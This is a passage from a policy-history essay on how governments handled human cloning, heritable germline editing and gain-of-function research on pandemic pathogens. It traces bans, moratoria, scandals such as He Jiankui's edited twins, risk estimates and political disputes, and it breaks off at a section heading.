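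The American deadlock was repeated at the United Nations. In August 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. The United States and its allies insisted on including research cloning, and after nearly four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which a government can read as banning all human cloning or almost none. The declaration passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, India and South Korea, which all had an interest in stem-cell research, voted against it.

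Legislators also had to choose whether to ban a specific technique or the result. American bills usually described somatic-cell nuclear transfer. A Canadian law of 2004 forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique", so it will still apply if somebody finds a new method, which is where the British law of 1990 failed.

### What later became feasible, and what became ordinary

Research cloning was pursued for its medical promise, but it was slow to produce results. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported deriving stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but both papers turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group succeeded in 2013 in Oregon, one of the states with no cloning law. Publicly funded laboratories in California could not use those cells because Mitalipov had paid the women who supplied the eggs, which California forbids.

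By then most researchers had found another way to make stem cells. In 2006 and 2007, Japanese and American teams learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or embryo. This removed much of the reason for cloning embryos to obtain stem cells, the use that had blocked a federal ban for a decade. Congress still did not pass the ban. Seed was long forgotten, and no cloned child had appeared to revive the issue.

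Monkeys proved much harder to clone than sheep. In 2010 Mitalipov's group reported a cloned monkey pregnancy that ended after 81 days. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned macaques, the first primates made by Dolly's method. The team produced them with nuclei from a fetus, transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogates. When it used cells from adults, as cloning an adult human would require, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the two infants that were born soon died.

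Cloning other animals has become a modest business. The FDA concluded in 2008 that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were safe to eat, and breeders use clones mainly as breeding stock. In 2016 the polo player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of a favourite mare in the final of the Argentine Open. Companies will clone a dead cat or dog for about $50,000. These customers can tolerate a method that usually fails because the failures happen to surrogate animals, where customers don't see them.

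The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. It is restricted instead by the FDA's claim of authority over it, limits on federal funding and some state laws. The newer legislative question concerns embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm. McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, reports that no American law settles when such a model should count as an embryo. The question is related to cloning, but the old cloning bills would not have covered these models either, because they specifically described nuclear transfer.

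### Why there are no cloned children

No one is known to have cloned a child. A company linked to the Raëlians, a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed in December 2002 to have done so but never produced any evidence. Many people in the late 1990s would have been surprised that human cloning had not happened. Karpf found that the magazine *WIRED* repeatedly predicted it between 1997 and 2002. "If I don't do it, someone else will", Seed wrote there in 1998. A February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. One biotechnology executive told the magazine that it had probably happened already, because it was "too bloody easy".

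Prohibition was probably not the main reason that there are no known human clones. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and Fukuyama argued in 2002 that such laws can work without stopping every breach, as laws against murder do. But if bans were the main cause, we would expect to find clones where bans were weak or absent. The United States has no known clones, even though it had wealthy enthusiasts, a lightly regulated fertility industry and, in most states, no statute against cloning.

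The alternative explanation is that cloning was dangerous and few people wanted it. A clinic would have needed many egg donors and surrogates, and would have had to expect miscarriages and sick infants. Infertile couples could turn to IVF or to donated eggs and sperm, which usually gave them a healthy child, often one related to both of them. The remaining demand came from people who specifically wanted a copy, such as a few bereaved parents and eccentrics. Companies did sell cloned animals where customers wanted copies and tolerated the losses, which supports this explanation.

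Karpf adds that a rogue scientist would have needed a whole team willing to deceive its university and risk its careers, and that private investors seldom pay for research that uncertain. This argument partly supports each explanation. Governments that withdrew their money expressed disapproval, but they also left few likely funders for the years of work that might have made the method safer. The argument is weaker for a private clinic abroad than for a university, though such a clinic would also have lacked the skill.

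Danger and lack of demand seem to have done more than the bans to prevent human cloning. The failures in monkeys occurred in capable laboratories working legally and with state support, so the bans alone did not create the technical barrier. It is hard to say how much the bans added, because hardly anyone with the necessary skill has tried to get round them. We would learn more if cloning became as safe as IVF. The FDA would then lose its stated reason for refusing permission, and Congress would have to take up the question that the commission left open in 1997. Reproductive cloning would still be a crime in Britain.

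## What happened with germline editing?

Governments forbade human germline editing decades before anyone could do it. By the early 1980s researchers could make heritable changes in mice by injecting DNA into fertilised eggs, but the DNA lodged in random places and most of the eggs failed, so the method was too unreliable for any doctor to offer to parents. Even so, in 1983 the American activist Jeremy Rifkin persuaded dozens of religious leaders to call for a ban on making heritable genetic changes in people.

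In 1985, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which Berg had called for in his 1974 letter, published guidance for researchers who wanted to try gene therapy. The committee would consider proposals to change a patient's somatic cells, but would not "at present" consider any to alter the germline. The first approved trial of somatic gene therapy began in 1990, five years after this guidance.

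Germany and Britain restricted germline modification in 1990, in the embryo laws that also dealt with cloning. German law made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to alter the genetic information of a human germline cell that might be used to start a pregnancy. The German government's main justification was that failed experiments would harm the resulting children. In Britain, no clinic could get a licence to alter the genes of a cell that was part of an embryo. The law did not cover changes to an egg or sperm before fertilisation, a gap that Parliament closed in 2008.

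Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention followed in 1997. It allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. About thirty states have ratified the convention. A Council of Europe committee re-examined the article after CRISPR arrived and kept it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022), the committee clarified that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation, though laboratory research may continue.

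These bans were easy to pass because in 1990 no clinic, investor or patient stood to lose anything by them. Their early success is therefore weak evidence about whether governments could have agreed on them once the method worked.

### CRISPR and the first edited embryos

Older editing tools required a new protein for each stretch of DNA. With CRISPR–Cas9, which researchers described in 2012 and used in human cells by early 2013, the cutting protein stays the same. A short piece of RNA, easy to order and cheap to make, guides the protein to the matching sequence, where it cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell then rejoins the ends, often with small errors that disable the gene. To repair a mutation, a researcher would supply a template, which the cell sometimes copies instead.

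In March 2015, as rumours spread that somebody had tried germline editing in human embryos, two groups of scientists published warnings. One was the call in *Science*. The other, in *Nature*, came from Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four colleagues. They wanted researchers to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory, partly because a public outcry could damage the somatic therapies their field was developing.

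The rumoured paper appeared in April in *Protein & Cell*. Junjiu Huang's group in Guangzhou had targeted the gene behind the blood disease beta thalassaemia, using embryos that could not develop into a child because two sperm had fertilised each egg. The group injected 86 embryos, and 71 survived for two days. It tested 54 of them and found that CRISPR had cut the gene in 28, but only four contained the repair from the supplied template. The edited embryos were also mosaics (their cells did not all carry the same DNA), and the group found unintended cuts elsewhere in the genome. Huang told *Nature* that the method would have to work nearly every time before anyone tried it on normal embryos.

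The experiment showed that CRISPR could change a human embryo but was far from good enough for clinical use. Desirability then became the main question for specialists, who assumed the technique would improve and argued about what to allow when it did.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The organising committee, which included Paul Berg, set two conditions for clinical use of germline editing in its statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015). The committee said it would be irresponsible to proceed "unless and until" the questions of safety and efficacy were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It judged that no proposed use met these conditions and wanted the matter revisited regularly. It supported laboratory research on embryos as long as they were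 not used to start a pregnancy.

Two weeks later, Congress added a rider of about a hundred words to the annual spending bill, forbidding the FDA to spend money reviewing proposals for trials of edited embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Why human germline editing might never be legal* explains that the FDA would regulate an edited embryo as a gene therapy, so a clinic would need the agency's permission for a trial. Since the agency cannot consider an application, nobody can lawfully begin one. Congress had failed for years to pass a cloning law because its members disagreed about embryo research. The rider avoided that dispute by not restricting privately funded laboratory work, and it was attached to a bill that had to pass. It lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Undark's *Embryo Editing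 and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes it as an annual fixture of the past decade.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further than the summit had. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" after much more research, and listed ten criteria. Doctors could edit only to prevent a serious disease, only where there was no reasonable alternative, and only by changing a gene known to cause the disease into a version that is common and healthy. The other criteria covered evidence, oversight, follow-up over several generations, and openness. The committee asked for continuing public participation, but no longer made broad consensus a condition. *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible* (2017), an article for clinicians, called the move "the clearest break from prior norms".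 The committee conceded that some opponents might find the criteria so strict that no trial could meet them.

### He Jiankui

On 25 November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to produce gene-edited children. Within hours, He Jiankui announced that twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, had already been born.

The team had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. It used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. People born with a particular 32-letter stretch of DNA missing from both copies of this gene are highly resistant to the virus. The team said it edited 16 of 22 embryos and transferred 11 of them in six attempts before the twin pregnancy. A third child was born to another couple in 2019.

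Neither twin received the natural 32-letter deletion. One had new, unstudied changes in both copies of the gene. The other had one normal copy and one that was missing 15 letters but may still produce a working protein, so she was probably not resistant to HIV. The data also suggested that both girls were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. They had not needed the edit, because clinics can already wash sperm so that a man with HIV does not infect his partner or child. The girls bore the risks of the experiment for, at best, some protection against an infection they could avoid in other ways.

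The consent form described the work as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and that other men had given blood in place of the fathers so that the clinic would not detect HIV.

The Chinese health ministry had forbidden clinics in 2003 to manipulate the genes of human embryos for reproduction, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. So in December 2019 the court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of a general offence, practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

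After the trial, China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021 and allows up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. A 2024 government guideline bars clinical research on germline editing until, among other things, "broad social consensus is reached", as the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* reports. That is nearly the wording of the 2015 summit. Enforcement may still be uneven, because Chinese regions and institutions differ in their capacity to govern research, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to laboratory work.

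The 2003 rules did not stop He Jiankui's experiment, but because of them he had to work in secret, deceive a hospital and forge a document. The scandal ended the project after three births. The rules would have deterred someone less willing to take risks.

### A moratorium proposed and declined

The second international summit opened in Hong Kong two days after the news broke. Its organisers called the experiment irresponsible and said that the risks were still too great for trials. In the same statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials. (In medicine, translation means turning laboratory results into treatments.)

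In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries published a call in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical germline editing. The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two CRISPR pioneers, as well as Berg, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, who had all sat on the committee of the 2015 summit. They proposed that governments pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could decide to allow it if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and established that its citizens broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue. The signatories preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty, which they thought would take too long.

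Opponents of a moratorium mostly agreed that nobody should use germline editing yet. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, preferred strict regulation. She worried that a moratorium would have no clear end and offer no route to responsible use. Others thought a moratorium was redundant where the law already banned such use, and that rogue scientists would ignore it. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired a World Health Organization committee on the subject, doubted that a vague moratorium was the answer.

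The proposed moratorium had a time limit and set out how a country could leave, so the worry about an endless pause does not apply to it. The objection about rogues is stronger, although it counts equally against regulation. The moratorium would have added a public commitment by governments not to let the first country with a promising technique decide for everyone. The academies did not take it up and instead convened an international commission to work out the pathway.

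### Did "whether" give way to "how"?

The commission published its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, in September 2020. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones, and found that they could not yet do so. It then described the first uses that a country might permit.

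| | 2015 summit | 2017 US committee | 2020 commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Questions of safety and efficacy resolved | Credible data on risks and benefits | Reliable, precise edits in human embryos, without unwanted changes |
| Purpose | No fixed limit | A serious disease or condition | A single-gene disease that causes severe illness or early death |
| Change to the gene | No fixed limit | To a common version linked with ordinary health | To a common version known not to cause the disease |
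| Alternatives | Weighed against the risks | No reasonable one | None of the couple's embryos would be healthy, or at most a quarter would and embryo testing has already failed |
| The public | Broad societal consensus | Continuing participation | A national debate before a country decides |

The commission added that nobody should edit and transfer an embryo that was already free of the disease, because the resulting child would face the risks of editing for no benefit.

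Critics charged that the scientific bodies had stopped asking whether to edit future children and were asking only how. The Geneva Statement of 2020, by Baylis and others, made this charge and called for a "course correction" in the debate. The critics had some good evidence. The demand for consensus disappeared between 2015 and 2017, and at Hong Kong George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School and another member of the 2015 committee, said it was time to move on from ethical permissibility to the path to the clinic. This shift resembles the narrowing of debate from ends to means that Evans found in earlier decades.

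The commission's defenders could reply that describing how something would have to be done does not amount to recommending it. They could add that the commission's criteria were the tightest of the three, and that its members left the decision to each country. The African Academy of Sciences' *A Consensus Study Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that the members wanted a debate about ethics, religion, cost and access before that decision. The World Health Organization's committee was considering governance at the same time.

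In practice, though, a list of conditions can be read as permission. He Jiankui's application for ethical approval cited the 2017 report as support, even though the experiment broke several of that report's criteria. There were alternatives, the edits were not common variants, and the work was secret. The charge is therefore fair against the academies' reports from 2017 to 2020, but less fair afterwards. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers wrote that the safety evidence was missing, "nor has societal discussion and policy debate been concluded" (quoted in Undark).

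National laws hardly followed this shift. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. Most countries had no specific policy on laboratory research, while 23 prohibited it and 11 explicitly allowed it. The survey counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes, so some of the 75 prohibitions may be as hard to enforce as China's was in 2018.

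### The case for allowing it

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by having their IVF embryos tested and choosing a healthy one. Testing can't help when every embryo will inherit the disease. This happens when both parents have a recessive disease such as sickle cell, because each has two faulty copies of the gene and can only pass on a faulty one. It also happens when one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease and one parent has two. Editing might be the only way for these couples to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them.

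Few such couples live in rich countries. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 such couples for beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa thousands for sickle cell disease. But few people in those regions can get IVF, so the first customers would probably live elsewhere.

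Supporters also compare editing an embryo with treating the patient later. Somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars, and some have caused fatal immune reactions. In an embryo, the editing tool would have to reach only one cell. Lucas Harrington, who went on to found an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Because the correction would pass to the child's own children, it might also rid a family of the disease for good.

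Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises that company, would begin with couples who have no alternative. If the method proved safe, she would consider extending it to women who produce only a few embryos and might otherwise need many rounds of IVF. That extension would conflict with the commission's rule about healthy embryos. Editing works best at or soon after fertilisation, days before anyone can test the embryos, so the clinic would have to edit all of them, including the healthy ones.

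The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be acceptable in principle if it served the welfare of the future child and did not deepen social division. It also refused to describe editing as prevention, since an embryo in a dish is a possible person and the parents could use a donor, adopt or have no child. The council thought editing was closer to a treatment for infertility. That is a more modest justification, but still a serious one, because most societies accept IVF for people who want a child of their own.

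Some objections would apply even to a safe method. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that parents would mostly use editing for traits that society rewards, and that some would feel obliged to follow. Some supporters agree that enhancement would be the main use. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement", because embryo testing already deals with nearly all the relevant diseases. Experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait such as intelligence, which depends on very many genes. Still, a dozen births a year is a small market, so investors in the technique may be expecting to sell enhancement.

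Supporters often cite a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of them, a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. However the two answers are interpreted, they do not show the consensus that the 2015 summit called for.

### New companies and better editors

Several companies announced in 2025 that they wanted to edit human embryos. The best funded, Harrington's Preventive, had raised almost $30 million by the time it launched. Its reported backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (KTVU, *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*). Harrington wrote that preventive editing, "if proven to be safe", could be among the century's most important health technologies (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified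 babies*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues had found a prohibition with exceptions.

Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence part of its pitch. One of its founders has talked about running gene-editing trials in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project, closed at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders, having lasted less than a year. Its co-founder Cathy Tie had told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and to confine itself to research for now. That September it was testing its method on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This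 startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal rider, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a Biopolitical Times post by a group that campaigns against heritable editing. A state law seems unlikely to oblige the FDA to review what Congress has forbidden it to review.

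CRISPR–Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos repair such cuts badly. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University found that the technique could damage or delete whole chromosomes in up to half of an embryo's cells. In June 2026 the same laboratory described using a base editor in human embryos. A base editor chemically changes one letter of DNA and nicks only one strand. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined.

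When the team injected the editor as RNA, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions. When they injected it as a ready-made protein, 8 of 25 reached the later stages of growth in the dish, about when a clinic would transfer them. But seven of the nine embryos whose individual cells they compared were mosaics at one target gene. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could approve an embryo whose untested cells carry a different version of the gene.

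The version that *Nature* published in September was more cautious than the preprint. The researchers now reported some large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR–Cas9 (AZoLifeSciences, *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development*, 2026), and Egli said it was "currently not possible" to use the method safely in patients. The edits would also have failed the academies' criteria. The team chose well-studied targets, and one edit, which switches off a gene to lower cholesterol, is not known to occur in nature.

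Reactions to the preprint showed that the old argument was still unresolved. The chemist Alexis Komor told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) defended the laboratory work but called for at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

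In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies had already called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call in November, after news of the embryo-editing companies (ISCT, 2025, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) base the case on a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. The lack of medical need would remain even if editing tools improved. The organizations behind the call represent people who develop somatic therapies, so they lose little from a moratorium and protect their field from the outcry that Lanphier feared in 2015. They may still be right, but their call is little evidence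 of how firms with money in embryo editing would behave.

Their moratorium is not binding, and some countries are still working out their position. South Africa's national ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing in 2024, but in November 2026 researchers there were asking under what circumstances, "if any", to allow it, according to a notice listed with the Center for Genetics and Society's *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos*. In the United States, where most of the new companies are based, the main legal barrier is still the FDA rider. Undark heard that people at the Berkeley meeting were already talking about its removal. Congress could remove it by leaving a paragraph out of a spending bill, without voting to allow edited children.

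## What happened with gain-of-function research?

The US government funded gain-of-function research for years before most people had heard of it, so the public argument began after there were already results, whereas governments banned germline editing before anyone could do it. Much of the argument has been about what counts as gain-of-function research, because every restriction has to define which experiments it covers, and no definition has satisfied both sides.

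Biologists say an organism gains a function whenever a change gives it a new or stronger trait. Examples include bacteria that make insulin and a vaccine strain that grows unusually well in eggs. The dispute is only about changes that could make a dangerous pathogen worse.

### An early list of worrying experiments

The first warnings came from people worried about terrorism. In 2001, Australian researchers working on pest control reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Later that year, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. A National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink then considered how to keep biological research from helping terrorists. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the committee's report, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be discussed before anyone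 carried them out or published them, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen more transmissible and enabling it to infect new species.

The Fink committee proposed reviewing this research rather than prohibiting it. The local committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work would review the experiments, and a national board would advise them. The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not require scientists to submit their plans to it. The main checks on a project were still NIH's ordinary review of its scientific merit and the laboratory's own safety committee.

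### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, the bird flu strain H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. Almost all had caught it from birds, and some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily among people. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference about a version made in his lab that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had made a different virus that could also spread this way. NIH had funded both projects.

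These two studies were the demonstration in this case, showing that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals. Dolly had shown, without putting any person at risk, that human cloning was probably possible, but the H5N1 studies produced a virus that might start a pandemic. The laboratories had already taken that risk before outsiders could ask whether the experiments were worth it.

The dispute was therefore about publication. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work, the first time it had made such a recommendation. Officials hoped to give the full papers only to people who needed them, but could not find a practical way. Fouchier also explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported publication, unanimously for a revised version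 of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad, then granted one. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

On 20 January 2012, while the journals were waiting, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in their efforts to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wrote that they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and their precautions, so they plainly expected to resume. The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over, except in countries whose governments had yet to settle their rules. The US government published two sets of new policies the following month, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

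The flu researchers paused after finishing their experiments, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 did so before running the experiments they feared. The flu pause delayed the follow-up studies by about a year, but there is little sign that it changed them.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because one of its laboratories had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. In July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom on NIH's campus. The CDC then admitted that it had sent another laboratory a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, and none of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. But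 defenders of the flu research had relied on assurances that the best American laboratories did not make such mistakes.

That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause did not cover tests of natural viruses unless researchers expected the tests to enhance them, and agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected about twenty NIH projects, and NIH later exempted about half. Several of the exempted projects aimed to develop animals in which to test treatments for MERS, which was then killing people in Saudi Arabia.

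### Benefits, accidents and definitions

In late 2014 the journal *mBio* published the case for each side. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, wrote *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They estimated the danger by multiplying three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic

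US records for high-containment laboratories handling tightly controlled pathogens showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. If an infected worker has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million people, the expected toll is 0.002 × 0.05 × 20 million, or 2,000 deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. On their most pessimistic assumptions, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 1.4 million.

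This range is too wide to count as a measurement, and both ends depend on the assumption that a virus that spreads between ferrets would also spread between people and remain deadly. Fouchier objected that the infection rate came from ordinary laboratories, whereas the one in Rotterdam had extra barriers and vaccinated staff, and he put its risk many orders of magnitude lower. But his estimate relied on the safeguards working as designed, and the accidents at the CDC showed that they sometimes don't. There was also a partial precedent in 1977, when a flu nearly identical to strains from the early 1950s spread around the world. It probably came from a laboratory stock or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating naturally would have changed more by then.

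The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argued the opposing side in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments*. They had argued that such experiments produce knowledge hard to get in other ways. The ferret studies, for example, gave governments a reason to keep preparing for an H5N1 pandemic that some experts had thought impossible. Supporters also hoped that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted this, because officials sequence only a fraction of bird viruses, often too late, and a mutation may have different effects in different strains. They wanted to spend the money on safer research, including vaccines against many kinds of flu.

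Lipsitch and Inglesby seem to have been right that the practical benefits were uncertain, but Imperiale and Casadevall had the better case on definitions. The pause used a term that covers a large part of microbiology and applied it to viruses that pose quite different problems. It stopped work on animal models for testing MERS treatments, which hardly anyone considered reckless, and the government then had to grant exemptions so that work could continue. Critics of the research had already partly accepted the point about definitions, since they wrote about "novel potential pandemic pathogens" instead of gain of function.

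At first the argument was mainly about how to handle the results of such research, rather than whether to do it. The Fink committee asked how to keep dangerous knowledge from the wrong people, and the advisory board in 2011 had to decide what should be published. A few outsiders went further, including the *New York Times*, which said in a January 2012 editorial, "An Engineered Doomsday", that the research should never have been done. By the summer of 2014 specialists were openly divided over whether to do such research, and rival groups were collecting signatures. The shift among specialists therefore took place between late 2011 and mid-2014. The researchers' own pause falls within that period, and the funding pause came just after it.

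Nearly all the objections to gain-of-function research were about its consequences. Few people think altering a flu virus is wrong in itself, as many do about cloning a child. The debate still went beyond laboratory safety, because an escaped virus could kill people anywhere in the world, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk.

### Few projects reached the reviewers

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for the risk-benefit study that was supposed to settle the matter. The draft, about a thousand pages long, appeared in December 2015. Gryphon found that most gain-of-function experiments added little to the danger of the natural virus, but that a small number could make an accident much worse. Records of laboratory mistakes were too poor for firm estimates of absolute risk, so the study mainly compared modified strains with natural ones and could not settle the dispute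 between Lipsitch and Fouchier over how likely a disaster was. In 2016 the advisory board agreed that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, but it did not list them.

In December 2017 the first Trump administration lifted the pause. Such experiments now needed approval under a new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the framework as the product of six years of debate. It covered only experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It excluded enhancement for surveillance or vaccine development. The factors reviewers had to consider included whether a safer method could answer the same question.

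By early 2023 the department's panel had examined three projects. It approved the first two, flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, in 2018 without telling the public. *Science* revealed the approvals in February 2019, and Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that nobody outside the government could see the reasons for them.

The count is low partly because the panel saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and the agencies applied a narrow definition. In 2023 federal auditors criticised the department for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The pause and the framework together delayed the most disputed flu research for about four years, and then the same two scientists received permission to continue. Other researchers may have dropped ideas without submitting them, and a count of reviews would not include those.

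### COVID-19 and the parties

The COVID-19 pandemic brought gain-of-function research to wide public attention. NIH had given EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, grants to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. In 2016 NIH had decided that the Wuhan experiments fell outside the funding pause, provided that the researchers stopped work and reported the result if a modified virus grew much better than the original.

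In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had made the grants, told the Republican senator Rand Paul that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul insisted that it had. Fauci was using the government's regulatory definition, while Paul was using the broader everyday one. In 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense of the term.

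The viruses in the published Wuhan experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source. Investigators still disagree about whether some other laboratory accident started the pandemic, and many virologists think the virus came from animals sold at a market. Even proof of an accident would not necessarily implicate gain-of-function research, since a worker can catch a natural virus collected in the field. In politics, however, the question of whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic merged with the question of whether gain-of-function research was to blame.

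Stricter rules had not been a partisan cause before this. Barack Obama's administration imposed the 2014 pause, and Donald Trump's lifted it. After 2021, much of the argument in Congress was about who was to blame for the pandemic. Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing in July 2026, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). The next month, a Senate committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress (Global News' *Fauci faces possible contempt charge after U.S. Senate committee vote* (2026)).

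Some states acted on their own. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023, though there is little evidence that anyone in the state was doing such research. A bill in Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, did not pass.

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

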